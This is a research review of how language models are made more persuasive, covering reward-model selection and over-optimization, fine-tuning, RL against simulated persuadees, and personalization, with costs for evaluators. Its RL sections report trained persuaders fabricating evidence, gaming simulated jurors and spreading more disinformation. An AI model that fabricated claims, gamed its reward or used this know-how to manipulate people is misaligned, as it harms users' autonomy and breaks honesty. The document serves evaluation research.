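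A reward model might overrate replies that are very long or full of statistics. For example, it could learn from ordinary conversations that replies with more facts tend to be more persuasive, and then favor replies with so many facts that people stop reading. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar problem in training methods that don't use a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not prevent over-optimization.

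More training data delays the problem. Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and that beyond this, more data led to better replies and less over-optimization. They couldn't find a neat rule for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the gain can never exceed

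s × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K measures how far selection moves the model from its usual replies, and for best-of-k selection it equals d² in the curve above. M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is roughly the share of them that are relevant to a given prompt. With 12 candidates and plenty of data, the limit is 1.77 × s, slightly more than the 1.63 × s that the simpler formula gives for a perfect reward model.

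The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K is larger than the data term, generating more candidates can't raise the limit and risks over-optimization. Since K grows with the logarithm of k, the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the amount of relevant data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The rule accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in their results. They conclude that optimizing against a reward model is much like picking from a set of random draws with noisy information about which is highest. This supports using the simple formula for best-of-k selection.

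None of this shows where over-optimization would begin in persuasion. The labels in these experiments were much cleaner than one person's change of opinion, so a persuasion reward model might need far more data to choose among as many candidates without over-optimization. Hackenburg and colleagues used only one value of k in each study, so their results can't show whether persuasiveness peaks as k increases. Choosing from 12 or 20 candidates is mild selection by the standards of Gao and colleagues, which suggests that more candidates could still have helped.

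### Detecting over-optimization with new participants

To detect over-optimization, an evaluator can randomly assign new participants to receive replies chosen from different numbers of candidates, such as 1, 12, 100 and 1,000, with everything else the same. The evaluator then compares the average effect the reward model predicted for each group with the measured effect. Over-optimization has set in if the predicted effect keeps rising with more candidates while the measured effect falls. If the measured effect only levels off, the extra candidates waste money but don't make the replies less persuasive.

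Old conversations, even ones left out of the reward model's training data, can't replace tests on new participants. They contain few replies as extreme as those that score highest out of hundreds, and the reward model is most likely to be wrong about such replies. A second reward model trained on different people's conversations is a quick first check because it won't share the first one's random errors. But it may share systematic errors, such as scoring long replies too highly.

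The groups need to be large because, under the assumptions in the table, going from 12 candidates to 100 adds only 0.8 pp. With a standard deviation of 15.5 points, detecting a difference of that size takes about 5,900 people per group, which costs about £35,000 for two groups at £3 per conversation. Comparing 1 candidate with 100 takes only about 730 people per group, but it can't show whether the effect peaked somewhere in between.

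Accuracy, reply length and the share of people who leave early are also worth recording, because they may change before the persuasive effect falls and can help explain why it falls.

### What the training data would cost

At an assumed £1.50 per conversation, which pays for seven and a half minutes, 56,283 conversations would cost about £84,000. This is half the earlier estimate, which assumed 15 minutes per person. It may be too low, because the average conversation took longer than seven and a half minutes. Neither estimate includes staff, computing or the new participants needed to test the result.

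For an evaluator with a single commercial model, building a reward model brings little gain for the effort compared with testing prompts. The information prompt was 2.29 pp more persuasive than the plain instruction, while the reward model added an average of 0.63 pp to the commercial models. A reward model is more worthwhile for an evaluator with several models to test, because it can choose replies for all of them. Hackenburg and colleagues used the same reward model with seven models.

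Evaluators can also train a reward model on conversations they have already paid for. A prompt search with 25,600 conversations would produce nearly half as much data as the *Science* reward model used, as long as the evaluator kept each transcript with the person's opinions from before and after the conversation.

A smaller dataset might be almost as good. If data limits the gain and nearly all of it is relevant to every issue, the rule from Aouad and colleagues implies that using a quarter of the conversations would reduce the largest possible gain by only about 6%. The loss would be greater if conversations about housing do little to improve the reward model's predictions about immigration. Before paying for more data, an evaluator can check this by training reward models on a quarter, a half and all of the existing conversations and seeing whether their predictions on the remaining topics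 are still improving.

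## Training the model itself to persuade

Choosing among replies takes extra computation for every message. Training changes the model itself, so its ordinary replies should become more persuasive. The model can also learn tactics it would otherwise rarely use, such as finding out what worries a person before asking for anything.

There is less evidence that training a model to persuade works on people than there is for prompting or reward models. In the largest experiment, training the model to imitate successful conversations added almost nothing to its persuasiveness. Most researchers who have used RL tested their models on other language models instead of people.

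### What each method optimizes

Let p(y | x) be the probability that a model writes reply y after conversation x, and let p₀ be the same probability before training.

SFT makes the replies in a set of chosen examples more likely. It maximizes

average of ln p(y | x) over the examples

The training examples leave out failed replies, such as ones that annoyed people, so the model gets no direct signal to avoid them.

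Preference optimization uses pairs of replies to the same x, a winner y₊ and a loser y₋. One version, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), measures how far training has raised the winner relative to the loser:

h = ln[p(y₊ | x) / p₀(y₊ | x)] − ln[p(y₋ | x) / p₀(y₋ | x)]

Training then minimizes the average of (h − c)², where c is a target set by the researchers. Before training, h is 0. If c is 1, training pushes the odds of the winner over the loser toward about 2.7 times their original value. The fixed target discourages ever-stronger preferences for the winners, which matters when some of them won by luck.

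In RL, each of the model's own attempts earns a reward r, and training maximizes

average of r − β × (distance between p and p₀)

The distance is the same measure as K in the rule from Aouad and colleagues, and β sets its weight. Best-of-12 selection moves a model at most about 1.6 units from its usual replies. RL can move it much further, which increases both the possible gain and the risk of over-optimization.

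### Why imitating successful conversations added so little

In the second experiment of the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The baseline versions were trained on 100,000 ordinary conversations instead, so both versions of each model could hold a conversation.

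SFT increased the persuasive effect by 0.26 percentage points (p = 0.230, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.7). Even the top of that range is less than a third of the 2.32 points that the reward model added to the same models. The reward model's gain didn't detectably depend on whether the model had gone through SFT (p = 0.558).

Noise in the data probably explains much of this, because a conversation can look like a triumph when the arguments were ordinary. Suppose researchers keep the best sixth of their conversations, which is roughly the ratio of 9,270 to the 56,283 that trained the reward model. If the results follow a normal distribution, the chosen conversations lie on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Let S be the standard deviation of the measured results and s that of the conversations' true effects. Then

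apparent advantage = 1.5 × S

true advantage = 1.5 × s² / S

If S is 15.5 pp and s is assumed to be 3 pp, the chosen conversations look 23 pp better than average but are actually only 0.9 pp better. A model that imitated them perfectly would gain about 0.9 pp, and a real model would gain less because its imitation would be imperfect.

The reward model was trained on equally noisy results, but it was also trained on the conversations that failed, and its training could be applied at every turn of a conversation. A larger set of examples would not necessarily make SFT more effective, because keeping more conversations means including less successful ones. Collecting more data and still keeping only the best sixth would leave the true advantage at 0.9 pp. It would help more to measure each example's persuasiveness more accurately, for instance by giving the same argument to many people and keeping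 the arguments with the highest average effect.

SFT's one clear effect was to raise the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points. The training examples included conversations by GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have learned some of that stronger model's behavior.

### An experiment in which training on arguments helped

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, by Antony Dalmiere and colleagues, seems to contradict this result. The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups. Each person read ten short texts, all from the same source, on ten issues, such as whether to add seats to the Supreme Court, and rated their agreement before and after each text.

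| Source of the texts | Average change in opinion | Change beyond neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 | |
| Llama (8 billion parameters) trained on conspiracy texts | 0.103 | 0.046 |
| The same model after SFT on arguments | 0.178 | 0.122 |
| The same model after SFT and then IPO | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 | −0.002 |

The changes are in points on the study's own rating scale, not percentage points. Dividing the difference between two groups by the standard deviation gives Cohen's d, which is easier to compare across studies. SFT on arguments improved on the previous stage by d = 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.51. IPO then added only 0.03.

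The baseline accounts for a good part of the difference from the *Science* study. Dalmiere and colleagues started from a model that had learned to write like conspiracy websites, and text in that style may be a poor argument for, say, keeping the penny. The Llama models in the *Science* study could already argue competently when told to. Some of the d = 0.30 may therefore come from teaching a model to write an argument at all. The earlier training had also made the model comply with requests to persuade, so the result can't show what SFT would do to Llama as released.

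The training data support the same conclusion. For SFT, Dalmiere and colleagues used claims paired with arguments from a dataset that Anthropic published in 2024, apparently without limiting them to arguments that had changed readers' minds. They used data on those changes only for IPO, which paired a more persuasive argument with a less persuasive one for the same claim. SFT therefore helped by teaching the model to write arguments, and further training on which arguments work added no detectable benefit. On this reading, the two studies largely agree.

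They also measured opinions differently. Averaging ten issues per person removes much of the noise, which shrinks the standard deviation and makes d larger. If changes on the ten issues were unrelated, averaging would shrink the standard deviation by a factor of about 3.2, and a d of 0.30 would correspond to less than 0.10 on a single issue. With the 15.5 pp standard deviation from the *Science* study, that is about 1.5 pp. Most people probably don't react to the ten issues independently, so the true figure is likely higher.

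The finding on IPO is weak evidence that preference optimization doesn't work. With about 170 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of d = 0.30 or more, and the confidence interval for IPO extends to about three-quarters of the gain from SFT. The preference pairs also came from the same arguments as the SFT data, so they added little new information. The researchers didn't preregister the study, which they attribute to an oversight.

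The result for GPT-4 is harder to believe. It did no better than a neutral text, even though it had instructions to persuade and information about each reader. In the *Science* study, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by about 7 percentage points. Counting how often GPT-4 tried to persuade would show whether it hedged or gave balanced overviews instead. The study's own analyses also disagree. The plain averages show no difference between GPT-4 and the neutral text, but a supplementary analysis that adjusts for people's starting opinions puts GPT-4 0.127 points higher for a typical reader. The two should roughly agree in a randomized experiment, so this study doesn't establish that an 8-billion-parameter model is easily made more persuasive than GPT-4.

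### Reinforcement learning against simulated persuadees

Reinforcement learning requires thousands of scored conversations. Researchers usually generate them by having a second language model play the person being persuaded, which costs little and can be repeated as often as needed. The reward is then based on that model's self-reported opinions.

In the experiments by Cheng and You, the simulated persuadee chose one of seven positions, from strongly oppose (1) to strongly support (7), and

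reward = score of its final position − score expected without the message

In one study, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained to persuade one with 8 billion. Over three rounds of conversation, the average gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The trained model also did better against two models it had not encountered in training, improving from 1.34 to 1.67 points against Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.86 against Qwen2.5-7B.

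These numbers depend heavily on which model plays the persuadee. The small model gained 1.34 points against Mistral without any persuasion training, while DeepSeek-R1, the strongest persuader that Cheng and You tested, gained only 1.27 against Llama. Choosing a more compliant persuadee therefore raised the score far more than RL did, and we can't tell from the scores which simulated persuadee is most like a person.

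A single score at the end of a conversation also gives little indication of which turn made the difference. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, added a score for every turn. Their simulated persuadee has a hidden psychological profile, such as a strong dislike of pressure. After each reply, the system checks how likely the persuadee would be to answer yes to questions about whether it feels understood and more open to the proposal, and turns the answers into a belief score B between −1 and 1. The reward for a turn is half the change in B. Adding up the turns gives

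total reward = reward for the outcome + λ × (final B − initial B) / 2

The outcome reward is highest if the persuadee accepts the proposal and lowest if the persuadee rejects it, and λ is the weight on the belief score.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios on topics such as health care and financial advice. The best version trained only on outcomes reached 35.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had instructions but no such training, reached 25.8%. Most of the improvement came from conversations that would otherwise have ended undecided. Putting too much weight on belief cut acceptance to 30.0%, because the model could earn reward by making the persuadee more receptive without securing a commitment.

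The trained model opened with a question about the persuadee's concerns in about 80% of conversations and moved on to concrete plans later. This resembles deep canvassing, which did worse than a plain instruction with real people in the *Science* study. The results may differ because agreeing to a medical appointment isn't the same as changing a political opinion. But Liu and colleagues also wrote rules under which the simulated persuadee accepts only once its concerns are resolved and becomes more resistant when an argument is repeated too often. The model may have learned to ask first because it works under those rules, without learning much about how to persuade people.

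The strategy also worked on simulated persuadees other than the one used in training, although all of the persuadees follow the same rules. On a subset of 60 scenarios, the trained model won acceptance 75% of the time from GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of the time from Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Rewards learned from real donations

Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, came closer to using human behavior. They started from 1,017 conversations in which one person had asked another to give money to Save the Children. From these they trained three predictors, for whether someone would agree to donate, how much they would give, and whether they would go back on what they had said. The reward combined them:

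reward = w₁ × predicted agreement + w₂ × predicted donation − w₃ × predicted change of mind

The persuader still trained in conversations with a simulated persuadee, and it learned which of 27 strategies to use at each turn.

The predictors were weak. On conversations left out of training, the donation predictor explained 15.5% of the variation and the change-of-mind predictor 6.3%. The agreement predictor explained 1.5%, which wasn't distinguishable from zero, yet it had the same weight in the reward as the donation predictor. Zeng and colleagues judged the trained systems by the same predicted rewards, so a rise in predicted agreement is almost no evidence that more people would agree. The researchers acknowledge that errors in the predictors can affect what the system learns.

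None of these three RL studies tested its trained model on people. Cheng and You recruited 45 participants, but only to read transcripts and judge whether the simulated persuadee's opinions changed in reasonable ways.

### What a model learns from an artificial audience

A model playing the person being persuaded can be swayed by things that wouldn't sway a real person. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors in games built from historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Another model played the juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in that probability. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check whether it was making things up.

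Against a stubborn juror who started at 0.1, training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. The largest possible rise was 0.90. Invented claims also increased, from about one per game to more than six. Training against the stubborn juror produced more fabrication than training against a neutral one, and the fabrication carried over to tasks outside the training, such as persuading a buyer to view a house.

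Some of what the models learned seems to exploit the simulation. They began to use lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which refers directly to the number the juror had to report. Such a line seems unlikely to persuade a voter. Fabrication may also partly exploit the simulation, since false claims gave no detectable advantage with people in the *Science* study.

Not all of the fabrication was deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, versions from later in training identified fewer of them as false. Combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few honest examples and a penalty for misconduct gave the best balance between persuasion and honesty. An evaluator imitating an actor who must stay honest would need similar safeguards.

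*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used a simpler method and did check one of its models with people. Two 8-billion-parameter language models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. An audience of 20 simulated people, each with its own biography, chose between two versions of each text. The models then learned to imitate the version most of the audience preferred and, in a second variant, to predict what the audience had thought of both.

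In the one comparison with real people, participants made 925 judgments of product descriptions and preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time. The simulated audience had preferred the same model's descriptions 55.9% of the time. This is the best evidence so far that a gain in simulation can carry over to people almost in full. But it covers one model and one task, and participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, without having to buy anything.

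The side effects look very different in absolute terms than in relative terms. The table shows the percentage of messages an automated judge flagged before and after the second variant of training.

| Flagged behavior | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in a campaign | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Disinformation in a campaign | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
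| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior on social media | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Llama's disinformation fell in the same task. For two of the three tasks, the abstract pairs a gain with a side effect from a different training run, so those pairs don't show how much misconduct accompanied a given gain. But misconduct increased in nine of the ten comparisons in the table, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful.

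Training a model to persuade several kinds of receiver may make it harder for the model to exploit the quirks of one. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes a training setup that draws each receiver at random from a set of mathematical models of how people update their beliefs. Some of these models follow probability theory exactly, and others give too little weight to unwelcome evidence. A varied set can still leave out something that all real people do, so tests with people are still needed.

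### Training on the opinions of real people

No published study appears to have used RL to train a large language model on measured changes in real people's opinions, though a company could have done this privately. The closest published work either uses human data to build a predictor, as Zeng and colleagues did, or uses human reactions for SFT.

Training on conversations with real people is difficult partly because a person can't start the same conversation over. Common RL methods have the model try several replies from the same starting point and reinforce those that score above the group's average. This cancels out the persuadee's stubbornness when the persuadee is simulated, but with real people each attempt needs somebody new, so a high reward may only mean that the model met someone easily persuaded. Using the same assumed figures as before, the quality of the conversation would account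 for (3 / 15.5)², or about 4%, of the variation in reward.

Noise like this slows training but doesn't prevent it, because the errors average out over many conversations. A run with, say, 100,000 participants would cost £300,000 at £3 each. A platform could collect far more data at almost no cost from what its users already do.

Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, showed how much such data already exists. They collected 180 million posts by company accounts on Twitter and found about 1.6 million pairs in which the same account posted similar messages within 45 days but one drew many more likes. Matching the posts removes much of the noise from differences in audience and timing. They trained small models to turn the less popular version into the more popular one, and report that these models outperformed others 13 to 100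 times larger on their tests. However, likes don't measure changes of opinion, and other events could have made one post more popular.

A cheaper option would be to use the scores of a reward model like the one in the *Science* study as the reward in RL, then test the trained model on new participants, though training could again over-optimize for those scores.

### Developers' own training compared with larger models

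The largest gain in persuasiveness from training that anyone has measured in people came from a routine OpenAI update. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 release of GPT-4o was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 release.

In the trend the researchers fitted across all models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training adds 1.59 pp (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Matching the GPT-4o update would therefore take about 160 times as much computing power. Uncertainty in the trend alone gives a range of about 40 to 1,900 times, so the comparison supports only the general point that the update increased persuasiveness more than any likely increase in scale over a year or two would.

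The trend is clearest among the open models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, where persuasiveness rose by 1.83 pp for each tenfold increase in computing power (1.42 to 2.25). Among models post-trained by their developers, the rise was only 0.32 pp (−1.18 to 1.85). According to outside estimates, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 probably took about 5 and 12 times as much computing power as GPT-4o, yet both were less persuasive than GPT-4o's March release. Computing power is therefore a poor guide to which commercial model an evaluator should test.

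Nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed between the two releases of GPT-4o. If they were the same size, post-training that was probably done for other purposes increased GPT-4o's persuasiveness by more than ten times as much as training Llama to imitate persuasive conversations increased Llama's. The gain came with a 12.53-point drop in the share of accurate claims.

One reading is that a developer who trained a model specifically to persuade, with a large budget and real user data, could go well beyond any published result. Developers have the methods and the data, and the academic attempts have been small. Another reading is that the update mostly made GPT-4o state more facts, which a prompt can also achieve to some extent. Persuasion training might then add little to a model that already argues this way. The March release was most persuasive, and made by far the most claims, with the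 information prompt, which fits the second reading. But the reward model still added about 1 pp to its persuasive effect, so it hadn't reached its limit.

We can't tell from the published experiments which of these readings is right, because none has measured in people how persuasion training affects a leading commercial model. The 0.26 pp result for SFT comes from two Llama models and one way of choosing examples, so it shouldn't be taken as the effect of training in general. An evaluator at a company that controls a leading commercial model could test it before and after RL, with the same prompt and new participants. Detecting a difference of 1 pp would take about 3,770 people per version, which would cost roughly £23,000 in all at £3 per conversation. Adding a third group that talks with the model from before RL, using best-of-k selection, would show whether training achieves anything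 that choosing among replies can't.

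## Giving the model information about the person

Personalization tries to make a model more persuasive to one particular person, whereas prompting and training make it more persuasive to people in general. The idea became famous through Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. According to widely publicized claims, it microtargeted voters in the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election, sending them different messages based on their personal data.

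Personalization may be especially worrying because a language model can write a new argument for every voter at almost no cost. Experiments have produced different estimates of how much it increases persuasion, in large part because researchers compared the personalized model with different alternatives.

### A small gain from three methods

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalization. In the first experiment, they added the person's initial rating of the issue and written explanation to the model's prompt. In the second experiment, they used SFT on conversations, about half of which came with personal data. In the second and third experiments, they gave personal data to the reward model. For SFT and the reward model, the data also included nine other items, such as age, education, party, political knowledge, trust in AI and how important the person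 found the issue.

On average, personal data added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. The information prompt added more than five times as much.

The supplementary material breaks this average into 11 separate comparisons. Combining them by type of model, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives these results:

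| Version of the model | Gain from personal data | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion training or reward model | +0.39 pp | 0.14 to 0.64 |
| SFT only | +0.02 pp | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| Reward model, with or without SFT | +0.67 pp | 0.24 to 1.10 |

The 11 estimates of personalization's effect range from −0.20 to +0.94 pp, but seven of their confidence intervals extend above 1 pp, one as far as 2.17 pp. The paper's claim that the effect never exceeds 1 pp is therefore true only of the estimates. The estimates vary about as much as they would by chance if the true gain were 0.43 pp in every case. The study is good evidence of a small average gain, but it can't show which method uses personal data best.

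### What the GPT-4 debates measured

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personalization works well. In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued for a randomly assigned side. Some of the opponents, both human and AI, received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

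The odds of agreeing more with the opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher for people who debated a personalized GPT-4 than for people who debated a human without the data (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). The paper also expresses this as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The second figure follows from the first:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

This percentage excludes ties, where GPT-4 and the human were equally persuasive, and these are common on a five-point scale. If, hypothetically, 40 out of 100 comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would do better in about 39 and the human in about 21. GPT-4 therefore probably beat humans in fewer than 64% of all comparisons. The 64% is also not the share of people whose minds GPT-4 changed.

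The 81.2% compares an AI that had the data with a human who didn't, so it also doesn't isolate the effect of personalization. GPT-4 without the data already had odds 21.9% higher than a human, though that difference could be due to chance. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data does isolate personalization. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07), according to *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. Salvi and colleagues now say that this comparison alone can't establish that personalization gives GPT-4 an advantage.

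*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, published a month after the correction, still wrongly cites the original 81.2% figure as the gain over a persuader without personal data. Its own experiment can't measure that gain, because every model in it had the same kind of information about each reader.

The debate results are consistent with the *Science* study. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more. With the 15.5-point standard deviation from the *Science* study, that would be about 5 pp, more than ten times the 0.43 pp gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found. A rough conversion of the corrected interval to the same scale gives −0.3 to 7 pp, which includes both that gain and effects many times larger.

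Human opponents were also a weak baseline. In every group except the one facing the personalized GPT-4, people tended to end up closer to the side they had been told to argue. Salvi and colleagues found no sign that the six facts helped human debaters, and no clear difference in style between GPT-4's arguments with and without the facts. If the facts helped GPT-4, they probably changed its choice of arguments more than its style.

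*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that language models outperform humans in donation appeals across levels of personalization. Like other comparisons with humans, this one doesn't show how much the personal data contributed.

### Messages matched to personality

Single messages allow a cleaner comparison, because the same model can write one version for a particular type of person and another for a general audience. Matz, Teeny and colleagues did this with ChatGPT in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), which reports seven small studies on marketing, politics and health. They matched messages to people's personality traits, political orientation, moral values, or tendency to pursue gains or avoid losses. They report that the personalized messages shaped people's attitudes and intended behavior.

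Some of these outcomes, such as how persuasive people found a message and how much they said they would pay or donate, are weaker evidence than a change of opinion. People can admire an argument without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes studies of charity conversations in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they donated.

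Results for political messages tailored to demographics are less encouraging. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) says earlier research suggests that such tailoring gives a limited advantage. One of the earlier studies, by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, tested political microtargeting with language models, and the *Science* paper lists it among those that found limited, context-dependent or no effects. In their study of manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues suggest that findings conflict partly because researchers define and carry out personalization differently. Someone's age and party may help little in predicting which argument will persuade them, and a personality questionnaire may help more.

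### Five days with a model that remembers

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at Google DeepMind, used much richer data. In the study, 992 people talked to a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model had no information about them. Another group's model had summaries of their earlier conversations. A third group's model had a profile based on a questionnaire about personality, life events, hobbies and personal circumstances. The questionnaire took a typical participant 26 minutes.

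People rated both personalized models as much more tailored to them, by 0.67 standard deviations for memory and 0.79 for the questionnaire. But they felt no closer to these models, and in a test at the end, they were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from an AI.

After the first session, people were less willing to take advice from the personalized models, by 0.35 standard deviations for the memory model and 0.41 for the questionnaire model. The memory model had no memories on the first day, only instructions to personalize its replies, so at least part of the difference probably came from those instructions and not from personal data. The questionnaire group became more willing over the following days and closed much of the gap.

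Memory may have had two effects that would matter to a persuader. People who had talked with the memory model later accepted slightly more of an AI's plausible suggestions than the control group did (0.17 standard deviations). The number of personal details they shared also grew faster from day to day. Both results come from exploratory tests that the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. If the second result holds up, a model that remembers people could gradually collect more information to use to persuade them.

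This trial provides little evidence about persuasion itself, because the models had no position to argue for. The researchers also designed it to detect effects of 0.30 standard deviations, or nearly 5 percentage points on the scale used above, so it could easily have missed a gain as small as the one in the *Science* study.

| Experiment | Data about the person | Compared with | Format | Outcome | Result |
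|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, often with nine demographic and political items | Models without the data | Open conversation | Opinion, 0–100 | +0.43 pp |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | A human without the data | Timed debate | Agreement, 1–5 | Odds +81.2% |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | The same six facts | GPT-4 without the data | Timed debate | Agreement, 1–5 | Odds +48.7%, not significant |
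| Matz and colleagues | Personality, values, political orientation | Messages not matched to the person | Single message | Attitudes, perceived persuasiveness, intentions | Matched messages did better |
| Akbulut and colleagues, five-day trial | A long questionnaire or earlier conversations | A model without the data | Daily conversations | Closeness, advice-taking, sharing of details | Mostly no difference |

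Averaging the results of studies like these wouldn't settle the matter. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies that met its criteria, and their outcomes ranged from changes in attitude to ratings of the message. With so few studies, it would be hard to separate the effect of personal data from the other differences between them.

### Why a conversation already personalizes

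Even without a profile, a model gets information about the person from the conversation. By the middle of seven turns, the person has sent several messages saying what they think, what worries them and which arguments they don't accept, and the model can respond to all of this.

In the first experiment of the *Science* study, the model was given the person's initial rating and their reasons for it. Most people would reveal both in their first reply or two, so the experiment mostly measured the benefit of knowing them a few minutes early. Personal data should help more when they contain something the person wouldn't mention, or when the opening message matters a great deal.

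People revealed less about themselves in the GPT-4 debates than in open conversations, because they argued for randomly assigned sides. Someone defending school uniforms might privately dislike them. With a single message, the model can't learn about the person from their replies. If conversation makes personal data redundant, the data should add most to single messages, less to debates and least to open conversations.

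The strongest claims for personalization come from studies of single messages and debates, but tailoring single political messages to demographics seems to have helped little. Demographics may be a poor guide to what persuades someone. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* raises the possibility that personalization might achieve more in a conversation, where the model has several turns to use what it knows about the person.

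An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning each person to a single message or a conversation, and independently randomizing whether the model gets their data. If the data helped more in single messages than in conversations, conversation probably provides some of the same benefit.

### The most that targeting can add

Personalization can only help if different people respond best to different messages. Let e(i, m) be the effect of message m on person i. For a given set of messages,

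largest possible gain = average over people of [largest e(i, m)] − largest over messages of [average e(i, m)]

The first term is the effect when everyone receives the message that works best on them. The second is the effect when everyone receives the single message with the highest average effect. The subtraction matters because an actor without personal data would already be using that message.

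Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audience consists of two equally large groups.

| | Effect on group 1 | Effect on group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 12 pp | 6 pp | 9 pp |
| Message B | 7 pp | 10 pp | 8.5 pp |
| Best message for each group | 12 pp | 10 pp | 11 pp |

Without personal data, the best choice is to send everyone message A, which has an average effect of 9 percentage points. Perfect targeting raises the average to 11 points, a gain of 2 points.

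Now suppose the data identify a person's group correctly only 70% of the time. The average effects are then

group 1: 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 7 = 10.5 pp

group 2: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 pp

The overall average is 9.65 pp, and targeting adds only 0.65 pp. Getting 70% of the assignments right achieves about a third of the possible gain, because each wrong assignment gives someone the less persuasive message. Below about 56% accuracy, targeting does worse than sending everyone message A.

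Large differences between people don't guarantee that targeting will help. If message B moved group 2 by 5 pp instead of 10, group 1 would still be much easier to persuade, but message A would be best for both groups, so targeting would add nothing.

The formula also depends on which messages are available. A model that knows about someone's recent illness can write an argument that wouldn't otherwise exist, and adding that argument to the set could raise the largest possible gain. A test that only matches people to prewritten messages can't measure that increase.

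### Choosing the person instead of the message

An actor can also use personal data to decide whom to approach. In the average condition of the *Science* study, the persuasive effect was 15.2 pp among people who initially disagreed with the position the model argued for, and 9.4 pp among all participants. Talking only to those who disagreed would have raised the average effect per conversation by 5.8 pp, about 13 times the gain from giving the model information about each person.

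Part of this difference arises because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale. Whom it is best to approach also depends on the goal. In the petition study, signing rose mostly among existing supporters. Experiments that assign people at random can't measure the benefit of choosing whom to approach. An evaluator should report this benefit separately, because choosing well makes a campaign more efficient without making the model more persuasive to any individual.

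### Why weak results from thin data leave a large effect possible

The gain from personal data is the product of two numbers that no one has measured separately:

measured gain = share of the possible gain that the data capture × largest possible gain

The 0.43 pp gain from personalization in the *Science* study is consistent with very different gains from perfect knowledge of each person. If the data captured half of the possible effect, perfect knowledge would add only 0.86 pp. If they captured a tenth, it would add 4.3 pp, almost twice the advantage of the information prompt over the plain instruction. We can't tell from the study which is closer to the truth, so its result doesn't set an upper limit on the effect of better data.

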